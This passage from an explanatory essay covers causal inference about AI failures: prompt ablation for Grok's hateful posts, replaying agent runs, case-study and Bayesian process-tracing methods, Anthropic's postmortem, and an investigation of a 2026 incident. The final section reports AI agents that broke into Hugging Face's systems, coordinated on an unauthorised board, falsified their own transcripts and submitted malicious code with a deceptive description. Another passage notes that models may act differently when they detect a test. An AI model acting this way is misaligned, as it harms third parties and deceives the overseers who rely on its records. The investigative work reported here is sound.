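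It also assumes that "the same conversation without the line" means one with the same random numbers. Dawid and Musio describe some models that keep this noise the same in the imagined world and others that use new noise, and they call the choice of what to hold constant "a matter of imagination rather than science". With new noise, the probability that the assistant would have succeeded is 0.90, its success rate without the line. Tian and Pearl also caution that their approach is better suited to conditions that are fixed but unknown than to events that are inherently random.

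Repeating the draws is still useful for measuring a cause's effect. If it makes paired runs more alike, the difference between them is less noisy. Matched seeds can make a comparison of two training methods more precise in the same way.

### How xAI traced Grok's posts to its prompt

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The company blamed an update that had added outdated instructions to the prompt. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

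The programmer Simon Willison reproduced part of xAI's explanation on his blog (Willison, 2025). The company wrote that it had noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and run "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the responsible text. It named three instructions to Grok: to be blunt and not worry about offending politically correct people; to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering; and to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to put engaging the user above its core values and to reinforce opinions already in the thread, including hate speech.

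Removing lines and re-running the model is the right kind of experiment for this question, and xAI had the access to do it properly. But the passage Willison quotes doesn't include failure rates, the number of runs or results for individual lines, so outsiders can't judge how much each line contributed.

Removing lines one at a time can also mislead. If either of two lines is enough to cause hateful replies, removing just one changes nothing, so both look harmless. If the replies require both lines, removing either one stops them, so each looks like the whole cause. Testing all eight combinations of the three lines would distinguish these cases, and the same method would have worked for three of the changes in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

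xAI also blamed the prompt and not the underlying model. Ablating the prompt cannot support the claim about the model if every run uses the same model. xAI could have tested that claim by giving the same three lines to other models. If those models had remained civil, Grok's posts would have depended on both the prompt and the model.

### Finding the faulty step in a log

An AI *agent* works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. When it fails, a hundred steps may be suspect, compared with perhaps a handful of lines for a chatbot's reply. Developers usually look for the mistake by reading the log or asking a language model to read it.

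Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested how well language models do this. Their Who&When dataset contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems in which several agents worked together on real-world questions. An algorithm designed most of these systems, and people designed one, Magentic-One. The researchers defined a *decisive error* as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a failure had several such errors, they looked for the earliest.

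Three experts then spent 84 hours in total reading the logs to identify the responsible agent and step. They felt uncertain about 15 to 30 per cent of their annotations and settled those by discussion. So although the definition is about what would have happened after a correction, the labels record the experts' beliefs about it.

The researchers tried three ways of using a language model, mainly GPT-4o. It could read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake. Averaged over the two types of system, and over tests with and without the correct answer to the original question, the results were:

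| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5 per cent | 8.7 per cent |
| One step at a time | 32.1 per cent | 14.2 per cent |
| Repeated halving | 40.5 per cent | 13.6 per cent |
| Random guessing | 20.6 per cent | 11.6 per cent |

Of the three methods, reading the whole log was the best at finding the responsible agent but worse than guessing at finding the decisive step. Accuracy also fell as logs grew longer, and all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps in logs of 93 to 130 steps. They did better at finding overall patterns, and all three correctly identified which agent in Magentic-One caused the most failures. Errors about individual failures can partly cancel out when the results are added up.

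Newer models can probably read logs better than GPT-4o, but a high score against such labels may not show that they understand the failure. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that always naming the last step as the decisive one is correct 67 to 96 per cent of the time on existing tests. The same method did little better than chance on failures where a replay could confirm the decisive step.

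In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that someone reading a finished log cannot tell whether a step caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. For example, an earlier study of 150 logs listed poor checking of results as a type of failure, but found that it was also common in successful runs.

### Replaying the run from the suspect step

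The alternative is to return the agent to the moment before the suspect step, change that step and let it continue. DoVer (2025) edits an agent's plan or message at a saved point and resumes from there. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) keeps the earlier steps fixed, replaces a false claim with a correct one and lets the agent finish. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) draws a new version of one step from the same model and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Shah has validated this method only on artificial examples with known causes.

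A successful replay does not prove that the correction worked, because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. Canale and Soulis therefore compare the correction with a placebo. They restore a simulated retailer's back office to its state before the chosen step, replace the agent's action with the proposed one and run the agent from there five times. For the placebo, they do the same with the agent's original action. Their score, *causal repair*, is the difference between the two success rates.

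Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five runs with a corrected action and in one of five with its original action. Causal repair is then 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points. If the correction had no effect, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about one time in ten, so diagnosing a single failure requires more than five runs with each action.

Canale and Soulis tested 13 recent models on 62 failures that agents rarely recovered from without help. Grok 4.7 had the highest average causal repair, at 51.3 points, but the differences between individual models were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step reduced its score by 17.1 points, so choosing the last step does not work here as it does when answers are scored against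 labels.

This is better evidence than agreement with a label because it comes from what the agent did after the change. But it shows where someone could have prevented the failure, which may not be where the failure began. If the call centre's assistant misreads the refund policy at step 3 and makes the promise at step 9, making it reread the policy at step 9 may prevent the promise, even though the mistake happened at step 3.

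Investigators also have to decide whether to change what happened or only what the agent reads about it. Suppose an agent wrongly cancels an order at step 5. If investigators delete the cancellation from the agent's history but leave the order cancelled, they measure the effect of reading about the mistake. To measure the effect of the mistake itself, they have to restart before step 5 and leave the order open.

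### What a replay can miss

A replay can differ from the original run if the restored state is missing a detail, and the omission can be hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used a fixed script instead of a language model to test saving and restoring a simulated environment in 24 situations, with tools that sometimes failed at random. The restored copies were identical to the saved ones, but the replay then differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 situations when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when they failed 20 per cent of the time.

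The saved state had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Restored copies always matched one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the omission. Once the researchers restored the position as well, all 24 situations matched the original run. The differences never changed the script's final score, and the experiment doesn't show how much they would matter to a language model.

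Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend replaying the run unchanged and reporting how closely it matches the original. An exact match may be impossible when a model runs on its supplier's computers, as the researchers found in the one case they tried. In that situation, investigators can compare failure rates over many runs.

If unchanged replays never fail, they may be missing something important from the original run, or the failure may be rare. A failure that happens once in 1,000 runs has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in 100 runs. Producing 30 examples of it would take about 30,000 runs.

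Tool use also makes re-runs less reliable. Investigators can feed an agent the responses recorded in the log, but only while it repeats its original actions. If a correction leads it to open a different web page, the log contains no response for that page, and the live page may have changed since the failure. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) re-executes corrected runs on programming and mathematics tasks, but for web browsing it asks a language model to predict whether the correction would have worked, which is a judgement, like a label from someone who read the log.

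A replay may have to leave out much of the original situation, as the Hugging Face incident shows. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI's agents carried out about 17,600 actions over two and a half days and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. Investigators could run the same models on a copy of those systems, but they could not return the real systems and the people running them to their original state.

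A model may also behave differently if it detects signs of a test, such as a caller named "Test User" or a payment tool that is not connected to a bank. If the call centre's assistant became more careful for that reason, it might make no false promises with or without the suspect line. The managers could then wrongly conclude that the line was harmless. Replaying the original messages and making the tools look real reduce this risk but cannot rule it out.

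Finally, deleting a line from a prompt cannot show why training made the model react to that line as it does. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, wants independent investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and search their training data for similar behaviour, The Decoder reports. They can do neither without access to the model. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to study their influence, which requires training a new model. Because training involves chance, investigators would need to train several models with the suspect data and several without it. Using smaller models would save money, but investigators would then have to assume that the large model learned the behaviour in the same way.

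## What can evidence from inside one case show about its cause?

The managers of the invented call centre can't re-run the six months in which complaints fell, the way engineers can re-run a stored conversation. They do have records of those months, such as call recordings, staff rotas and the exact date of each change. The psychologist Donald Campbell, later a co-author of the textbook by Shadish and colleagues, at first thought that studies of a single case could show almost nothing about causes, but then changed his mind.

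Campbell and Stanley (1966) classed the "one-shot case study", in which a researcher observes one group once, as "pre-experimental". The same category includes the managers' design, a before-and-after comparison of a single group. Flyvbjerg's *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006) quotes their verdict that studies of one group at one time are "of almost no scientific value". By 1975 Campbell was criticising his own "earlier dogmatic disparagement of case studies".

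Campbell made his new argument in *"Degrees of Freedom" and the Case Study*. A researcher who knows a place well tests a theory on more than the outcome that prompted it. The theory has dozens of other implications for that place, and a careful researcher drops it if most of them turn out to be false. Campbell called this *pattern matching*. He pointed out that conscientious researchers often finish a case study without finding a satisfactory explanation. If a single case could fit any theory, they would always have too many explanations.

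If the assistant caused the fall in complaints at the call centre, handlers would have used it, complaints would have fallen for the queries it covers, and the fall would have begun when it was switched on. If the new staff caused the fall, waiting times would have been shorter and fewer callers would have complained about being kept on hold. All of these theories can explain a fall of 30, but some may not fit the other facts.

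Suppose a theory makes ten yes-or-no predictions about a case, and a useless theory would get each one right half the time. If the predictions are independent, the useless theory would get nine or more right only about 1 per cent of the time. The details of the case supply degrees of freedom in the sense that the theory has ten facts to match and nothing left to adjust.

Facts from inside one case do not supply the degrees of freedom that a regression needs for a standard error, because they are not further observations of the outcome. They are also rarely independent of one another. If ten predictions restate three independent facts, a useless theory with an even chance of being right about each fact would get all ten predictions right one time in eight. The researcher also chooses which details to check. Campbell therefore advised researchers to record every theory they consider and every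 implication they check, including the ones that fail. *Building in Degrees of Freedom Analysis in Case Study Research* (2016) describes a marketing version of his method, which researchers have used to compare how well four theories of group decision-making fit what happened in organisations.

Campbell's view of case studies changed less than Flyvbjerg suggests when he writes that Campbell turned 180 degrees and became one of their strongest proponents. A year after his article, Campbell still held in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* that watching events unfold is a poor way to find out what caused what, whether the observer counts things or describes them. His example was a plan for five anthropologists to spend five years studying a school reform in a city of 100,000 people. They arrived after the reform had started, had never studied another American school system and had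 no unreformed system to compare. Campbell said he didn't have enough faith to believe they could tell which events were due to the reform, but he would wait to see their results.

He thought others were better placed to judge, such as parents whose older children had attended the same schools before the reform, and teachers who had moved there from similar schools. These people could make comparisons that the anthropologists couldn't. At the call centre, a handler who worked there before and after the changes would be more useful than a consultant who arrived afterwards.

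### Two meanings of "observation"

Political scientists later named the two kinds of evidence that Campbell had compared. Rohlfing traces the terms to a 2004 chapter by Collier, Brady and Seawright. A *data-set observation* is a full row in a table of data. For the call centre, that might be a month, its complaint total and the changes in force. A *causal-process observation* is a piece of information about context, process or mechanism that helps show how an outcome came about. It doesn't need a counterpart in any other row.

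Suppose the managers find an email telling clerks to stop recording complaints that a handler settles during the call. A regression can't use a single email, because there is nothing to compare it with. But the email is better evidence of why recorded complaints fell than six more monthly totals would be.

Henry Brady gave a real example from the 2000 US presidential election. Television networks announced that Al Gore had won Florida about ten minutes before voting ended in the western counties, which are in a different time zone. The economist John Lott estimated from a regression that George W. Bush lost at least 10,000 votes there as a result. Brady asked what would have had to happen for that to be true. The announcement could only have deterred people who planned to vote in the last ten minutes. He estimated that there were about 4,200 such people, many of whom preferred Gore or would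 not have heard the news. He concluded that Bush had lost at most 224 votes.

Brady's reasoning is convincing, but it depends on general knowledge about voters, because he had to assume how evenly they arrive during the day and how many follow the news on their way to vote. In *Is Causal-Process Observation an Oxymoron?* (2006), Nathaniel Beck questioned whether anyone can observe a causal process. The managers can see the email and the lower totals that followed, but they have to infer that the email lowered the totals. That inference relies on knowing that clerks usually do what such emails tell them.

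King, Keohane and Verba would count the email as one more observation of a theory's implications. Their critics think this hides how much a single document can reveal. Both sides can accept that the email is informative because people have years of experience with clerks and instructions in other cases. Evidence from inside a case is therefore strongest when people have reliable experience of how the supposed cause usually works. They often have little such experience with new AI systems, so the evidence is weaker there.

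### Signs that a cause did its work

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has catalogued this kind of evidence. In *How to Learn about Causes in the Single Case*, she rejects the idea that a causal claim about one case always requires a similar case without the cause. For example, investigators at the US space agency NASA concluded that a failed seal in a booster rocket destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although they had no identical launch with a working seal for comparison.

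She represents the outcome in one case with an equation that, for the call centre, becomes

complaints = α × assistant + W,

where "assistant" is 1 if the centre uses the assistant and 0 if it doesn't. The number α (alpha) is the assistant's effect in this centre under its particular conditions, and W stands for everything else that affects complaints, including the other three changes.

A perfectly balanced trial with many centres would give the average of their α values. If that average were not zero, the assistant had an effect in at least some of the centres, but the trial would not show which ones. Cartwright compares this to knowing that Wally is somewhere in a *Where's Wally?* picture without having found him. A case study looks for evidence about α in one named centre.

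In her own example, someone swallows poison by mistake, takes an emetic (a drug that causes vomiting) and survives, and we want to know whether the emetic saved them.

| Kind of evidence | The poisoning | The call centre |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the effect, such as its timing and size | Her symptoms match the small amount of poison left in her body | Complaints fall when the assistant starts, for the queries it covers |
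| Intermediate steps | She vomits | Handlers give fewer wrong answers |
| Required conditions | She takes the emetic before absorbing too much poison | Handlers have time to read the assistant's replies |
| By-products | The vomit contains a lot of poison | Fewer callers ring back about the same query |
| Elimination of alternatives | She took no antidote, and few people survive this poison | The other three changes can't explain the fall |

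The first four kinds are direct evidence about the causal relationship. Eliminating alternatives is indirect, but it is the only kind that would establish the cause on its own. If nothing except the assistant could have reduced complaints, then the assistant reduced them. But it is hard to know that the list of alternatives is complete. For the other kinds, Cartwright says that the strength of the evidence depends on how closely it is linked to the conclusion and how sure we are that the link holds and that the evidence is true.

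A by-product is useful evidence when the managers would expect it only if the assistant was preventing complaints. Evidence that handlers used the assistant shows only that the supposed cause was present. A drop in repeat calls partly meets this test, though better-staffed telephones could also produce it.

Cartwright is right that none of this requires a second call centre. But the poisoning example relies on an implicit comparison, because someone learned the poison's survival rate from other victims. If half of all victims survived without treatment, the same facts would be weaker evidence that the emetic worked.

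She offers no rule for how much evidence is enough, and says the same problem affects randomised trials. Nobody has a formula for how much dropouts, broken assignments and participants who know their group together weaken a trial's result. The comparison is fair for many social trials. A well-run trial still has one advantage, because researchers can calculate how often chance alone would produce its result.

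### How Anthropic separated three faults in Claude

In early August 2025, users began reporting that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company could not at first tell these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and found three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

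| Fault | Began | What went wrong | What users could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs | Some users had repeated trouble while others had none |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips made very unlikely words probable | Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions |
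| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August | New code exposed an old fault that could discard the most probable next word | The same prompt could work once and fail the next time |

The foreign characters are a by-product in Cartwright's sense. A Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer is hard to explain unless something has gone wrong with how the system chooses words, whereas a weak argument or a clumsy sentence from Claude could have many causes, including chance.

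The timing and size of the routing error suggested that it caused the complaints. At first it affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed requests among its servers, which accidentally sent more of them to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply the same day, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, which explains why some users had much more trouble than others.

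The compiler fault shows why required conditions matter. A compiler translates code into instructions for a chip, and this one returned wrong results only with certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together. In December 2024 Anthropic added a workaround for a related problem, which unknowingly hid this fault too. It removed the workaround in late August 2025 because it believed it had fixed the cause, which explains how an old fault could cause new errors. Engineers also reproduced the wrong results with a short test program, which gave correct results on ordinary processors. That test was a re-run, and it made the explanation much stronger than the history of the incident alone could have.

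The evidence was stronger for some models than for others. Anthropic confirmed that the compiler fault had affected Claude Haiku 3.5. For Claude Opus 3, it had only user reports that were "compatible with this bug", which is weaker evidence because many other problems could have produced similar reports. For Sonnet 4, it could not reproduce the fault but removed the new code as a precaution. Its conclusions also changed. In a status report that Willison quoted on 9 September, Anthropic listed Sonnet 4 among the models affected by what appears to be the same fault. It added Opus 3 on 12 September in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). By 17 September it said only that the fault could have affected some Sonnet 4 requests.

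Anthropic's regular evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In 1976, Campbell recommended that when people close to a programme contradict the figures, evaluators should treat the figures as suspect until they understand why. Anthropic reached a similar view of its own tests and admitted it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

No single fault explained all the complaints. The routing error affected only Sonnet 4, so it could not explain problems with the Opus models. The corrupted output ended on 2 September and could not explain complaints from early August. An investigator who insisted on a single cause would have had to reject all three faults.

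### Four tests for a piece of evidence

*Process tracing* means testing rival causal explanations of one case against evidence of the steps between cause and outcome. In *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), Stephen Van Evera described four tests that differ in what an investigator learns when an explanation passes or fails.

To see how they work, let *p* be the probability of finding a piece of evidence if an explanation is true, and *q* the probability of finding it if the rival explanation is true. The *likelihood ratio* is p/q, or how much more probable the evidence is under the first explanation than under the second. If investigators look for the evidence and don't find it, the ratio is (1 − p)/(1 − q) instead. Bayes' rule then gives

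new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The table uses invented values of p and q. Each percentage is the probability of the explanation after taking the evidence into account, if it and its rival were equally probable beforehand.

| Test | p | q | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 (60 per cent) | 0.67 (40 per cent) |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 (66 per cent) | 0.10 (9 per cent) |
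| Smoking gun | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 (91 per cent) | 0.53 (34 per cent) |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 (95 per cent) | 0.05 (5 per cent) |

A *straw in the wind* is evidence that barely changes how likely a causal claim is to be true. For example, handlers are slightly more likely to say they like the assistant if it works than if it doesn't.

A *hoop* test is one that an explanation must pass to remain plausible, though passing it adds little support. If the assistant reduced complaints, the logs should show that handlers used it. A lack of recorded use would nearly rule out this explanation, but recorded use would support it only a little, since handlers may well use an assistant that has no effect on complaints.

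A *smoking gun*, by contrast, is strong evidence if found, but its absence means little. Suppose 30 of the original 120 complaints each month were about wrong opening hours, and these stopped on the day the assistant began to supply the correct hours. That would be strong evidence that the assistant worked, but even if it did work, the managers would be lucky to find such a clear trace. Similarly, the Thai characters in Claude's answers point strongly to corrupted output, but most users affected by that fault may never have seen any.

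*Doubly decisive* evidence is informative whether or not it is found. Suppose the assistant broke down for two months while the new staff stayed. A return to about 120 complaints would strongly suggest that the assistant had caused the drop, while a count that stayed at 90 would strongly suggest that the staff had. Such evidence is rare, and this example comes close to an experiment.

The tests differ by degree, without sharp boundaries between them. Failing to find evidence counts only if the search would probably have found it if it existed. If the agency deletes its usage logs after a month, missing logs don't indicate whether handlers used the assistant.

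### The assistant against the new staff

The managers can apply the same arithmetic to their own question. They start with two explanations they consider equally probable, that the assistant caused most of the fall in complaints or that the new staff did.

They first find that complaints fell only for the queries the assistant handles. They judge that this had a probability of 0.8 if the assistant was responsible and 0.1 if the extra staff were, because ten more people should have helped with every kind of query. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.1 = 8. The odds that the assistant was responsible therefore rise from 1:1 to 8:1, which is a probability of 8/9, or 89 per cent.

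Next the managers check the dates. The staff arrived two weeks after the assistant, in the same month, and weekly figures show that the fall began before the staff arrived. The managers give this evidence a probability of 0.9 if the assistant was responsible and 0.3 if the staff were. The staff can't have caused a fall before they arrived, but the second figure isn't zero because the early dip might have been a quiet fortnight that happened to come before their real effect. The ratio is 3, so the odds become 8 × 3 = 24 to 1 and the probability that the assistant was responsible rises to 24/25, or 96 per cent.

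Someone then reads the new recording rule. It tells clerks not to count simple queries that a handler settles in one call, which are mostly the queries the assistant handles, and it took effect on the day the assistant started. The rule therefore predicts both facts exactly as well as the assistant does. If the three explanations start with equal probabilities, the calculation is:

| Explanation of most of the fall | First fact | Second fact | Product | Final probability |
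|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 49 per cent |
| New staff | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 2 per cent |
| Recording rule | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 49 per cent |

The assistant's probability dropped from 96 to 49 per cent because the managers had left out a good explanation, not because the facts about the call centre changed. The assistant is still 24 times as probable a cause as the staff. More evidence that complaints fell for the assistant's queries would not help decide between the assistant and the rule, since both predict it.

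The managers need evidence that would look different depending on whether the assistant or the rule caused most of the fall. As in the earlier example, clerks could apply the new rule to recordings of old calls. If the rule caused most of the fall, the old average of 120 should drop to near 90. Suppose it drops only to 110, and the managers give this result a probability of 0.05 if the main cause was the rule, and 0.5 if it was either the assistant or the staff. The probability that the assistant was the main cause then rises to 88 per cent.

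### Where the probabilities come from

Nobody measured the 0.8 or the 0.1. Researchers who use Bayesian reasoning in process tracing disagree about what such numbers mean and how to get them.

Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman treat the probability of evidence under each explanation as a reasonable degree of belief, given everything the investigator knows. It need not be a frequency from other cases. In *Social Inquiry and Bayesian Inference* (2022), they recommend imagining a world in which one explanation is true, asking how surprising each piece of evidence would be there, and then doing the same for the rival. In an earlier article, *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017), they conceded that qualitative researchers cannot specify these probabilities unambiguously, but thought the calculation still useful for training intuition and finding exactly where two researchers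 disagree.

Suppose a union representative at the call centre objects to the figure of 0.1 and puts the probability at 0.4, because she believes the managers assigned most of the new staff to the queries that the assistant also handles. The first ratio is then 2 instead of 8, and the final odds of assistant against staff are 6 to 1, a probability of 86 per cent. The disagreement is about who answered which calls, and checking the rota can settle it. Differences in the starting odds are harder to resolve. Someone who initially gave the assistant a 10 per cent chance against the staff would finish at 73 per cent with the managers' original ratios.

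Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs want to derive the probabilities from an explicit causal model. In the procedure that *Process Tracing with Causal Models* describes, researchers first write down what they already know about how the variables affect one another. They then collect evidence from the case and ask which *causal types* were both likely beforehand and consistent with the evidence. A causal type describes how a case would respond to each condition. For example, one type of call centre would have fewer complaints with an assistant than without it, while another would have the same number either way.

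A model makes it harder to choose a convenient number for each new fact, because all the numbers must come from the same assumptions. Data from other cases can also inform the model. Suppose twenty call centres hired staff without introducing AI, and in two of them complaints fell for only one group of queries. That would give some support to the managers' figure of 0.1, but their case study would then depend on whether those twenty centres resemble their own. If a model's assumptions are wrong, its probabilities will be wrong even though they are consistent with one another.

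The political scientist Sherry Zaks is more critical. In *Updating Bayesian(s)* (2021), she examined the claims made for Bayesian process tracing, including that it deals fully with rival explanations and protects against confirmation bias. She concluded that in its current state the method introduced more bias than it corrected. This could happen at the call centre, where the managers already know that complaints fell only for the assistant's queries when they estimate how probable that was. If they want to keep the assistant, they may sincerely remember having expected that result. One precaution is to have somebody who hasn't seen the records write down the probabilities first.

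### Explanations that are true together

The calculation for the call centre treats the explanations as alternatives, so only one can be true. But the assistant, the staff and the rule might each have removed ten complaints. Zaks pointed out in *Relationships Among Rivals* (2017) that competing explanations are often compatible. For example, if Anthropic had treated the three faults in Claude as alternatives, evidence for any one of them would have lowered the probability of the other two, even though all three were real.

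In *Understanding Bayesianism* (2022), Andrew Bennett, Charman and Fairfield replied to Zaks that researchers can always restate their explanations so that they exclude one another. For example, "the assistant and the staff both contributed" can be a separate explanation from "only the assistant contributed" and "only the staff contributed". This solves the logical problem, but with four changes there are fifteen combinations in which at least one contributed, and the managers would need to estimate the probability of every piece of evidence under each. Few people could give that many different, well-founded estimates. Asking which change caused most of the fall avoids the long list, but leaves out the possibility that no single change did.

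### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying 8 by 3 assumes that the two facts are independent once we know which explanation is true. Suppose a supervisor tells the managers that complaints fell only for the assistant's queries. If they multiply by 8 again, the odds rise from 24 to 1 to 192 to 1, a probability of 99.5 per cent. But if the supervisor learned this from the same spreadsheet, her statement adds no evidence, so the right ratio is 1.

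Evidence can also overlap in less obvious ways. A burst of complaints about holiday opening hours might have ended just before the staff arrived. This would make complaints fall early, and only for queries the assistant handles, even if the staff caused the later improvement. Under the staff explanation, the early fall would then make it more likely that only those queries were affected. If that probability is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the second ratio is only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. The odds of assistant against staff become 12 to 1, and the probability that the assistant was the cause is 92 per cent instead of 96.

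Ten emails from one project team may provide little more evidence than two, and treating them as independent can make a weak case look almost certain. Fairfield and Charman's approach handles this by asking how probable each new piece of evidence is, given both the explanation and all the earlier evidence. This is mathematically correct, but the judgements get harder as evidence accumulates. By the tenth document, an investigator has to imagine that one explanation is true and the other nine documents already exist, then judge how probable the tenth is.

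### Explanations that nobody listed

The calculation can compare only explanations that someone has thought of. When the managers compared the assistant with the staff, the two probabilities had to add up to 100 per cent, even if neither explained the facts well. Their list still leaves out the simpler form and anything that happened outside the call centre.

Fairfield and Charman advise researchers who think of a new explanation to go back and judge how well it predicts all the existing evidence. In their view, it doesn't matter whether the explanation came before or after the evidence. Zaks doubts that this prevents researchers from inventing explanations to fit the evidence. The defence is that an explanation tailored to the facts should start with a low probability, because it could have been otherwise in so many ways.

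For example, if the managers had merely guessed that the recording rule affected exactly the assistant's queries, that guess would deserve a lower starting probability than the assistant. If it were a quarter of the assistant's, the assistant's final probability would have been 77 per cent instead of 49. But the managers read the rule, so its wording is a fact about the case rather than a convenient assumption. Searching for documents that could reveal further explanations may improve the answer more than arguing over whether 0.8 should have been 0.7.

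### A ranking without an effect size or an error rate

If the evidence is sound, the managers can rank the explanations they considered. After the check on old recordings, the assistant ranks first, far ahead of the recording rule and the staff. The managers can also see which judgements this ranking depends on.

The 88 per cent probability that the assistant caused most of the fall doesn't show how large its effect was. "Most of the fall" could mean 16 complaints a month or 30, or more than 30 if other changes had increased complaints. Checking old recordings did show that the rule accounted for about 10 of the 30, but that figure came from recounting the calls, not from weighing the explanations. Similarly, Anthropic could report the peak share of requests each fault reached only where it had counted them. Its evidence that a fault was real did not show how much worse Claude's answers had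 become.

The 88 per cent is how confident the managers should be if their list and their judgements are right. It does not mean that their method gives the wrong answer 12 per cent of the time. A randomisation test has a known rate of false positives because the agency drew lots, but nothing in this case can show how often judgements like the managers' are wrong. Finding that out would take many cases with known causes. Engineers could create them by secretly planting faults in copies of an AI system and asking investigators to work out from the records what had happened. If the explanations to which investigators gave a probability of 88 per cent were right only 60 per cent of the time, there would be much less reason to trust their 88 per cent.

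## How far can transcripts, interviews and a model's own explanations be trusted?

To find out why complaints fell at the invented call centre, the managers could read stored conversations, interview the handlers and ask the assistant to explain its answers. Each of these can mislead. The stored conversations may not be typical, because somebody chose which ones to keep. Handlers have to guess how their work would have gone without the assistant, and the assistant's explanation may leave out whatever produced its answer.

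The investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident had problems of this kind. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit.

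The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

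### Missing and falsified records

On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. To check how complete this set was, they drew 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a writer in their transcripts. OpenAI traced six of the fifteen, then repeated the check with about 300 messages and put the share it could trace at roughly 30 per cent.

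For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that used the board. Some were already in the first set. The investigators drew another 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and linked six more to an agent in their transcripts. They concluded that the agents in these transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That is a fair best estimate, but the 95% confidence interval for 99 out of 100 starts just below 95%.

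The larger set changed their understanding of the incident. For example, they learned that a term they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name, and that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained falsified entries. All the falsifications found were small, obvious tests. More skilful ones would be harder to notice, so the true share could be higher. Wijk and colleagues argue that if agents had falsified records on a large scale, some half-successful attempts would probably have turned up. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a guess about how agents would have progressed.

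The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw the time. When they hid a known time and tried to recover it, the typical error was about 12 seconds. But most of these checks fell in stretches with many known times, and the worst error was about nine hours. An error that large could make an effect appear to come before its cause. One falsified entry appeared to predate the message board, and the investigators think the most likely explanation is a mistake in the timing, the order of the transcript or the classification.

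### AI agents as analysts

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent left out a large amount of data from an early graph, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

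The analysing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysing agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission. Wijk told the press that the AI analysis was "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

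The searches could also return false examples and miss real ones. One search of all the transcripts for agents that considered warning a human returned ten examples, of which the investigators judged three to six to be real. People can remove false examples by reading the results, but to find missed ones they have to read transcripts the search did not return. If they read 30 of those at random and find no example, the behaviour could still occur in about 10 per cent of the unreturned transcripts.

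Wijk and colleagues point out that such an investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. An analyst's credulity has the most effect on judgements about why agents acted and the least on counts of messages, because a program can produce those counts by matching patterns in the text.

### Which of the seven answers are causal?

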